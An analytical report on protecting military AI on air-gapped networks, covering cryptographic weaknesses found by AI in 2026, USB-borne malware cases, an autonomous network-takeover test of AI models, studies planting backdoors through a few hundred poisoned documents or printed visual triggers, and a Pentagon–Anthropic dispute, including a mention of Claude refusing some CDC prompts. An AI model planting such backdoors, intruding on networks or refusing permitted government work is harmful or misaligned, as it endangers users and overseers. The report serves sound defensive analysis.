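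Tags are commonly 128 bits long, which allows 2¹²⁸ different tags, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With a sound algorithm, a forger without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Someone who sent a billion forged messages every second for a year would make about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ attempts and have roughly one chance in 10²² of getting even one accepted. Real attackers instead steal the key, take over a computer that holds it, or look for a flaw in the algorithm or the software.

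Now suppose the enemy inflates a rubber tank in a field. A drone photographs it, calculates the correct authentication tag and sends the picture to headquarters. The picture arrives unaltered and the tag matches, but the detection model classifies the decoy as a tank with a score of 0.93. The deception required no forged data, because the picture accurately shows what was in front of the camera.

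If a third of the apparent tanks in the area are rubber ones that look the same as real ones on camera, the chance that this picture shows a rubber tank is one in three, both before and after headquarters checks the tag. The check rules out tampering between the drone and headquarters, but it provides no evidence about what is in the field.

Encryption doesn't ensure that a message arrives. An enemy can cut a cable or jam an encrypted radio or satellite signal without knowing the key. A unit that loses its protected link has to act on old information or switch to a less protected link. An enemy can also record a genuine message and resend it later with its valid authentication tag, so well-designed systems number or time-stamp messages and reject repeats.

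### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

The odds against guessing a tag assume that the algorithm has no flaw. In 2026 two AI companies used their own models to find weaknesses in some algorithms.

Anthropic published the first results on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two improved attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a possible standard. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model completed that research in about 60 hours. The other attack is on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Cryptographers study shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has left. Neither attack affected any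 system in use.

Public-key cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key, or check each other's signatures, without having shared a secret beforehand. The security of the most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST has therefore issued post-quantum standards based on different problems. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structures called lattices and are central to the US government's new encryption suite.

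Around the start of December, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the company saw no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies wrote that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose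 no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. The best public clue comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected. His advice fits the companies' recommendation to move to standards built on different mathematics, but it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

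Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies have not cracked it but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The danger depends on how much computing power an attack would need, and nobody has published that figure.

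The government's response is disputed. The New York Times reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it, according to Faisal's (2026) account of the Times story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei likewise reports a request to pause and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December, the agency pushed back on these reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar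 discoveries.

### What is known about military encryption

On 2 December, the NSA separately urged the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance lists several methods for operators to find and remove. The NSA didn't state that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them had been approved for national security systems. The NSA also suggested RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. That advice would be odd if the agency believed an enemy could already break RSA at that length, although it might also be avoiding hints about what the companies found.

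New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but older equipment will stay in service for years. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Reports differ on the general federal deadline. Otto gives 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures.

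Neither the government nor the companies have disclosed which military devices, if any, use the affected algorithms. Some military radios use shared keys that staff load by hand, and a weakness limited to public-key methods wouldn't affect those radios. Other equipment sets up its keys automatically using public-key methods, as web browsers do. The NSA also designs secret algorithms for some military uses, and outsiders can't judge whether the discoveries affect them.

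An enemy trying to manipulate a model would gain more from forging signatures than from decrypting messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Old reports might show an enemy what a model is used to detect, but reading them wouldn't change the model's current inputs. Someone who could forge a supplier's signature could pass off a doctored software update as genuine. Matishak and Martin report deadlines that put key agreement a year ahead of signatures, an order better suited to stopping an enemy who is storing messages than one who wants to plant false ones.

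A failure of encryption would affect some isolated networks more than others. SIPRNet and JWICS depend on encryption to keep outsiders away because they use shared long-distance lines, while a computer in a locked room with no link to the outside does not.

### Three assumptions

The argument for isolation depends on three assumptions. One is that the enemy stays outside the network. An enemy who steals a key, recruits an insider or gets an infected disc carried into the building is no longer an outsider, and most of the argument no longer applies. The National Academies committee, which called limiting access the first line of defence, wrote that testers cannot check for every possible breach. It recommended that the Air Force use several layers of defence, including a "zero-trust" design in which a user or machine gets no automatic trust for being inside the network.

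This expectation also assumes that the model was clean when it arrived. Isolation protects a model only once staff copy it onto the network, so anything an attacker planted earlier comes in with it. Acceptance tests can't completely rule this out, because the committee judged it intractable to test a model against every possible backdoor trigger.

The argument also assumes that the AI's inputs reflect what is really there. Encryption protects sensor data in transit, but an enemy who can manipulate what a sensor detects doesn't need access to the network. The committee noted that AI relies on sensor data free from enemy manipulation, and that this "may be difficult in operational environments". An armed force can inspect its own network and question its suppliers, but the enemy controls much of what the force's sensors detect.

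## Have attackers got into isolated networks before?

Attackers have got into isolated networks many times, nearly always through a USB drive that someone with legitimate access plugged in. Their targets have included the US military's secret networks, an embassy and a uranium enrichment plant. These cases test the assumption that isolation keeps attackers out, unlike break-ins at the Pentagon's transport contractors and other companies whose networks were connected to the ordinary internet.

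### The worm of 2008

In the autumn of 2008, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called agent.btz spread through US military networks on removable drives. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, gave the official account two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes his version: a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a flash drive, somebody plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code loaded itself onto Central Command's network, then spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems.

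Lynn explained the crossing in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, a Center for Homeland Defense and Security page that excerpts a Pentagon report of the talk. He said that until then the department "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

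Removing the worm took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives for most of that time. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were set up, and still had no answer more than a month later. The delay was partly due to the size of the military's systems, which *Lynn* (Pellerin, 2010) puts at 15,000 networks and 7 million devices at the time. Without a count of its computers, though, a military can't be sure which of them are clean.

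Some of the people who removed the worm doubted that spies were responsible. It was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, and switching off one Windows feature was enough to contain it. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, then added, "But who knows?" Lynn stood by his claim that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but gave no evidence. He agreed that it wasn't a very capable threat, and said this showed how badly the Pentagon needed a new approach.

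The dispute doesn't matter much for isolation, because on either account a program got onto secret networks. Lynn blamed a foreign state. If the doubters were right, a crude program got there without anyone aiming it, which is arguably worse for the defenders.

Nobody has shown publicly that any secrets left the networks. SIPRNet and JWICS, the secret and top-secret networks, had only very limited connections to the public internet, so the worm would have had trouble contacting whoever controlled it. Isolation may well have prevented secrets from leaking, even though it didn't keep the worm out.

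Infected drives also reached people doing support work. A column in The Register, *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026), reports that pilots used such drives to plan missions in Afghanistan.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, attacked the machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on air-gapped networks, cites media reports that the worm got in on USB drives. Stuxnet made the plant's centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, so they saw no reason to step in. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has confirmed this.

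The same combination would work against a military AI model, although Stuxnet itself did not involve AI. For instance, a program that lowered the vibration readings from a fleet of helicopters would cause the forecasting model to rate failing pumps as healthy. Any mechanic who checked the forecast against the same readings would also think the pumps were healthy.

Such an attack needs a lot of preparation. Stuxnet's developers had to know which controllers the plant used and how its centrifuges were arranged, because the code had to work without further instructions.

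### Seventeen toolkits

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware toolkit that could work across an air gap, which gives a fuller picture than a few famous cases could. It counted 17 over about 15 years, including agent.btz and Stuxnet. Four became public in the first half of 2020.

All 17 toolkits used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. All did some form of spying, and at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET found no case, actual or suspected, of a toolkit using radio, sound or any other covert signal. Attackers ran some toolkits entirely by remote control, through an infected computer connected to the internet. A few toolkits involved no internet-connected computer, which suggests that the attackers had someone on site to prepare the drive and collect the results.

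The Windows finding is slightly reassuring because large AI models usually run on Linux servers. However, the staff who load files into those models and read their output often use Windows desktops, so a Windows toolkit could still reach the data.

The finding about spying is harder to interpret because it follows partly from ESET's definition. The company counted only malware with a hidden channel between the isolated computer and the attacker, and that channel had to at least carry data out. This excluded any program that altered records without sending data out, so the study can't show how common such programs are.

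Some toolkits are probably also missing from the count because security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 toolkits ran for many years before anyone exposed them. Investigators are most likely to miss programs that attract little attention.

ESET's work also contains good evidence that isolation helps. Getting into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than getting into a connected one, and every known toolkit for doing so came from an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and patient group usually backed by a state. An air gap keeps out nearly everyone else. This is a great benefit to a power company worried about criminals, but a smaller one to an armed force, whose wartime enemies are likely to be states.

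### Cases since 2021

GoldenJackal is a spying group that nobody has firmly tied to a government. According to ESET, its tools were on computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus by August 2019, and its targets there included air-gapped systems. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country with a completely different toolset. ESET called it "quite unusual" for one group to build two toolsets in five years for attacking air-gapped systems.

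The embassy attack depended on people carrying the same drive back and forth between an internet-connected computer and an isolated one. The connected computer was infected and put malicious code on the drive. ESET believes someone then opened what looked like an ordinary folder on the isolated computer. The code saved details of that computer to the drive, and the attackers received them when the drive returned to the connected computer. They then sent back programs on the drive's next trip. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) explains that the user didn't have to open anything for these programs to run, because the malicious code was already running on the isolated computer. The drive carried stolen files out on a later trip. ESET never found out how the first computer became infected, and it inferred some of the steps from the group's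 other tools.

The clearest recent military case comes from Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force. In June 2026 it disclosed that malware had infected some of its USB storage, according to 倉持 (2026), in *その｢USBメモリ｣は誰がどこで入手した？*. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) summarises the findings the army published on 15 September. From April 2024, staff at a regional headquarters in Itami used infected storage on systems, including some with no link to the internet. Nobody detected the malware until February 2025.

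Army personnel had brought the storage in themselves, which the rules forbid, and the headquarters had registered it as official equipment during the response to the Noto Peninsula earthquake. Staff also hadn't done the virus checks that the rules required at every use. Investigators couldn't establish who had obtained the storage or where.

*Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (Newsweek, 2026) describes malware that reached Japanese army computers on fake USB drives. It cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which had seen internal army documents. Nikkei reported that six of eight drives carried the malware and that staff had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. The defence ministry describes the malware as an old type that only copies itself, and reports no spread to the connected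 systems and no leak. It has not confirmed Nikkei's claim of a link to China.

Both accounts could be roughly right if the drives were plugged into more than 50 computers but the malware infected very few of them. Either way, the infected drives were in use for about ten months, and they could have carried a more dangerous program for just as long.

These two military cases suggest that armed forces do not always become more isolated under pressure. The agent.btz worm arrived while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Japanese headquarters registered its infected storage during disaster relief. People in a crisis need to move data quickly and use whatever is available, so a headquarters that closes its official transfer points in wartime could end up with more unofficial ones.

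### Signals through the air

Laboratory researchers have found many other ways to get data across an air gap. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel is the best known for this work. Guri describes methods that use electromagnetic emissions, electrical signals, light, heat and sound. In one scenario, malware turns stolen fingerprint data into ultrasound, and a phone several metres away picks it up within seconds. New methods still appear regularly. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one from October that leaks data by controlling a computer's USB power, including by changing how a connected phone charges.

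Covert signals such as ultrasound carry data out of a computer that the attacker has already infected, so they don't explain how an attacker gets in. ESET knew of alleged uses in real attacks but of no case that researchers had publicly analysed, and it advised defenders to deal first with the techniques that known malware uses. A covert signal leaves less evidence than a USB drive, so some uses may have gone unnoticed. But an attacker has little need for one if a USB drive is already carrying data in and out of the network for them.

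Speed also limits what a covert signal can carry out of an isolated network. At 1,000 bits per second, a signal would take about an eighth of a second to send a 128-bit encryption key. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 billion bytes, or 1.12 trillion bits, and would take about 35 years to send. A single USB drive could carry the whole file.

### How many crossings an attack needs

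An enemy who wants to corrupt data on an isolated network needs to get something in once, but stealing a model also requires getting something out, which may take several trips. In the embassy attack, the drive had to go in and out twice before the attackers could receive a stolen file.

If each crossing independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, an attack that needs one crossing succeeds half the time, while one that needs four succeeds one time in 16. Real crossings aren't independent, because a drive that got through once will probably get through again, so the difference is smaller. But every extra trip gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

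Some of the equipment that protects isolated networks widens this difference between theft and corruption. A guard that passes data only inwards makes theft much harder, but corruption only needs a way in, which the guard leaves open. The Agent.btz worm fits this pattern, since it got in and spread widely but no theft has been proven.

Probing a model for weak spots takes many queries. The black-box attacks that NIST's taxonomy describes typically need up to about 1,000, and each query usually depends on the answer to the one before. If a removable drive carried one query in and its answer out each day, 1,000 queries would take nearly three years. But a program already inside the network could run the search itself and send out only the result, which could be small enough for even a slow covert signal. An air gap is therefore better at protecting the model file than at hiding the model's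 weak spots.

To corrupt data in a single crossing, a program has to find the right records on a network its developers have never seen, change them in a way that affects the model, and avoid raising suspicion, all without help. About half of ESET's 17 toolkits did work without instructions after entry, since their channels only carried data out. But their jobs were simple, usually surveying a computer and copying files, which is much easier to specify in advance than making a forecast wrong by a plausible amount.

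An enemy would probably have to spy first to learn how the system stores its data, as Stuxnet's developers must have done somehow. Spying first means crossing the air gap more times, which reduces the advantage of corrupting data over stealing it. An insider could supply the same knowledge without any malware. Guri's list of insiders includes Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, and Edward Snowden, who reportedly took NSA files out on portable storage.

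There is no public case of malware altering the data behind a military AI system on an isolated network. These systems are recent, armed forces rarely publish their failures, and a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake.

### AI as the intruder

Someone who gets into a network still has to find the model or its data and gain the rights to change them. In 2008 this took skilled people. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, published a test of how well AI models can do this alone. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the network's design for security, and it contained no deliberately planted way to break in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

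OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen in its earlier test networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range [test network] to hold for a lot longer".

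Progress has been fast. The AI Security Institute's previous benchmark was The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network where an attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

The December test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Military networks have people who watch for intruders, and the Pentagon sped up the rollout of monitoring software after the agent.btz worm. But agent.btz spread widely before anyone noticed it, and the Japanese infection lasted ten months, so a network without an alert defender is plausible.

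The models also started inside the network and could act on it continuously. They didn't have to cross an air gap, which would have been a serious obstacle. A model running in an outside data centre has to send each command and receive the result before it can choose the next one. If a break-in took 500 such exchanges and a USB drive carried one a day, it would last more than 16 months. Smuggling in the model itself would mean bringing in a very large file and finding powerful hardware to run it on. Some classified networks are now getting that hardware, along with capable commercial models. Nobody has published a test of whether an intruder could use those models to attack the network they run on.

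AI could also make it cheaper to cross an air gap. Isolation has deterred most attackers because the toolkit they'd need takes money, time and skilled programmers to build. The institute didn't test whether its models could write one, but the models did build their own tools for a difficult network at a median cost of $168 a run. If they can also write air-gap malware, many more groups could attempt what GoldenJackal did, and states could prepare a separate toolkit for each network they want to enter.

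## Can a model be corrupted before it enters the isolated network?

An attacker can get past an air gap by corrupting a model that the network's own staff will later bring in. In published experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, although the models were small and the hidden behaviour was crude. The risk to an armed force depends on who handles a model before it arrives and whether testers would notice a problem. The Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, have argued about both questions in court for much of 2026.

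### From public text to a classified network

A commercial language model passes through many hands on its way to a classified network.

| Step | What happens | Who could alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The developer copies much of the public web and adds text that it has bought or licensed | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page; data sellers |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text from this collection | The developer's staff; an intruder in its systems |
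| Fine-tuning | A shorter round of training on chosen examples shapes how the model answers; a contractor or the military may add another round | The people who write or label the examples; staff at each organisation |
| Packaging | Engineers save the parameters as a file and bundle it with the software that runs it | Release staff; authors of the bundled software; whoever controls the download site |
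| Import | A contractor or cloud provider installs the bundle on the classified network | The installer's staff; an insider with permission to transfer files |

Tampering after a model's release is easier to detect than poisoned training data. A developer can publish a hash, a short string calculated from the whole model file, and staff on the classified side can calculate it again. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so if the two match, the file almost certainly wasn't altered between release and import. But a model trained on poisoned text will also pass this check, because the poisoning happened before the developer calculated the hash.

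The best public description of how a model is imported into the isolated network is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit. Anthropic gives its model Claude to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test each new version with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human-written answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. This account comes from Anthropic's staff, but the government didn't dispute it.

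### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

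The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was narrow. A model that saw the trigger should produce gibberish, and otherwise it should write normally. The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

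perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Random text is much harder to predict, so its perplexity is much higher.

The team gave each model 300 test prompts and compared its output with and without the trigger. The text was visibly broken when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

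The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016 per cent. Some earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 documents, but getting 155,000 into a training set would be a large operation.

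The study doesn't settle why the number stays so steady. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. The trigger also rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text probably teaches the model little about how to respond to the trigger.

Getting the documents into the training data looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of a widely used public training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's data. Developers filter what they collect, and they have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the documents first, after which the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model.

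### Whether a backdoor lasts, and whether tests find it

Developers usually fine-tune a model between pretraining and release, which might weaken or remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through realistic fine-tuning, but they ran a simpler experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean data. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they drew no general rule from only three cases.

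Two experiments from 2024 suggest that backdoors can persist. In one, gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the other, backdoors were more likely to last in larger models, but the researchers hadn't planted them during pretraining.

An attacker could avoid the problem by poisoning the fine-tuning data instead. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 (the 8-billion-parameter version) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data in the Llama tests increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Outside contractors often write fine-tuning examples, so an enemy could try to get someone hired to do this work. This route may be more worrying for a military model, because there is less training afterwards that could remove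 the backdoor.

Testers would struggle to find a backdoor by chance. If the trigger is a string of ten random lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰ possibilities, or about 141 trillion. Someone who tried a million of them would have about one chance in 141 million of finding it. Near misses wouldn't help much either, since the language-switching and fine-tuned models usually behaved normally when they saw a phrase that resembled the trigger.

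Still, a model that suddenly produces gibberish is a nuisance that any analyst would notice. Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" in its summary of the study. An enemy would get more from a model that quietly left a certain bridge out of its summaries, but the experiments don't show how many documents it would take to plant that behaviour. The enemy would also have to get the trigger into something the model reads on the isolated network.

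### Poisoned vehicle detectors

Models that find vehicles in pictures learn from much smaller collections, and developers often start from public pictures because military ones are scarce. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) poisoned detectors of this kind at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They gathered 1,456 public pictures containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They added a small square pattern to some training pictures and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. If the backdoor worked, the detector would identify a tank in a picture with the square as a truck.

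The team chose a visible square because they thought an enemy was unlikely to get past military cyber defences and alter images digitally. A square can be printed and fixed to a real vehicle, so the trigger works even if the network is secure.

They tried nine sizes of square. The ranges below are for YOLOv10, the newer of their two detectors. The F1 score measures accuracy on clean pictures. It combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real objects the model finds.

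| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack worked much less well than it had on language models. An enemy would have to control about a third of the training pictures to fool the detector even occasionally, and that would lower the detector's accuracy on clean pictures enough for routine tests to reveal a problem. The attack succeeded most often against the older detector, YOLOv3, at 52 per cent, but YOLOv3's F1 score fell from 94 to 72 per cent.

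Even these figures may overstate the attack's success. The detectors often mistook other vehicles for trucks when the picture contained no square, sometimes as often as when it did. They may have learned mostly from the wrong labels and only partly from the square. Liezenga and colleagues nevertheless regard the higher success rates as a risk that armed forces should avoid.

The attack on the detector succeeded no more than 10 per cent of the time, even with up to 291 poisoned pictures (a fifth of 1,456), slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough for a language model. The two studies involved different models, tasks and planted behaviours, so it would be a mistake to treat 250 as a general figure for military AI.

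Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds unusual patterns badly, so the tool finds the part of each picture with the largest error and flags the picture if that error is abnormally large. It didn't need to learn from clean military pictures, which a defender may not have.

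The tool scored 0.941 on the military pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would rate a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 per cent of the time. An existing tool for finding such patches scored 0.902, and a method from factory inspection scored 0.538.

Half the pictures in this test were poisoned, which makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a similarly accurate tool catches 85 per cent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 15 per cent of clean ones. In a set of 1,000 with 400 poisoned, it flags 340 poisoned pictures and 90 clean ones. With only 10 poisoned, it flags eight or nine of them and about 149 clean ones, leaving staff nearly 160 pictures to check. That hardly matters for this attack, because so few poisoned pictures would probably leave the detector unharmed. It would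 matter for an attack that needed fewer pictures. A tool that looks for odd patches would also miss poisoning that used none, such as an air force always parking its bombers beside fuel trucks.

### A copy to practise on

Even a model that no one has tampered with can help an enemy if its weights are public. When an armed force runs a model that anyone can download, the enemy can download it too, calculate gradients on its own copy, test thousands of altered pictures or planted sentences, and keep the ones that work. In 2026 NVIDIA, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, offered its open models for air-gapped government systems. The air gap stops an enemy from seeing what the military's copy produces, but the enemy can get much the same output from its own.

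An attacker can practise an attack on a downloaded model without the developer seeing the queries, and nobody can withdraw the file once it is public. With a closed model, such as ChatGPT, the developer can see the queries and ban the account.

Fine-tuning the military's copy makes the enemy's copy a less exact match, but often not by enough to stop an attack. The attack on the toy truck detector, for example, can still work if fine-tuning shifts the weights a little without changing their signs. Larger changes might break the attack, and the enemy wouldn't know whether they had. The enemy also wouldn't know what standing instructions the military gives a language model, or what other documents the model reads at the same time.

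Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap: Foundation Models and the Covert Proliferation*, extend this worry to closed models, because anyone can query the commercial models on which military versions are built. They conclude that armed forces may need to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial general-purpose models. That would deny attackers a copy to rehearse on and keep poisoned web pages out of the training data. It would also mean training large models from scratch on data that the military controls, and the Pentagon is already short of secure computing power.

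Public weights have advantages for the defender too. The military can examine the parameters, run its own attacks on the model before an enemy does, retrain it in private and keep using it even if the supplier objects. Outside researchers can also look for faults. With a closed model, the military depends much more on what the supplier tells it.

### Can a supplier change a model after delivery?

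The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over contract terms. Anthropic let the military use Claude for most purposes, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of one of the hearings, calls the step unprecedented. One of the laws Hegseth used targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it.

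Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He added that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

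Anthropic replied that it can't alter or shut down a model on a Pentagon system. According to declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, the model is a fixed file that doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't reach it or see what users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the feature can't affect what the model does. The company has no technical way to enforce even its own usage limits. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would then test and decide whether to install.

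The government offered no evidence against this and moved to a different argument. Michael's next declaration, a week later, addressed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a new version before handing it over.

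The undisputed evidence favours isolation as a defence against changes to a model after delivery. A supplier can change a model on its own servers at any time, but it can't change a file on a network it can't reach. The government's later argument concerns subsequent deliveries. Leading companies release new models several times a year, and each one the Pentagon accepts is another chance to bring in something unwanted.

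The government had some grounds for concern about that. Acceptance tests can't cover every trigger. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which shows that a supplier's choices in training can stop a government user from doing its work. Michael also said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time for an exception to a redline, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

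Anthropic had answers to these points. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the company worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The company had stated its usage limits openly in its contracts, and the Pentagon had worked under them for two years. In that time Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting for a top-secret facility clearance.

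### Two courts, two answers

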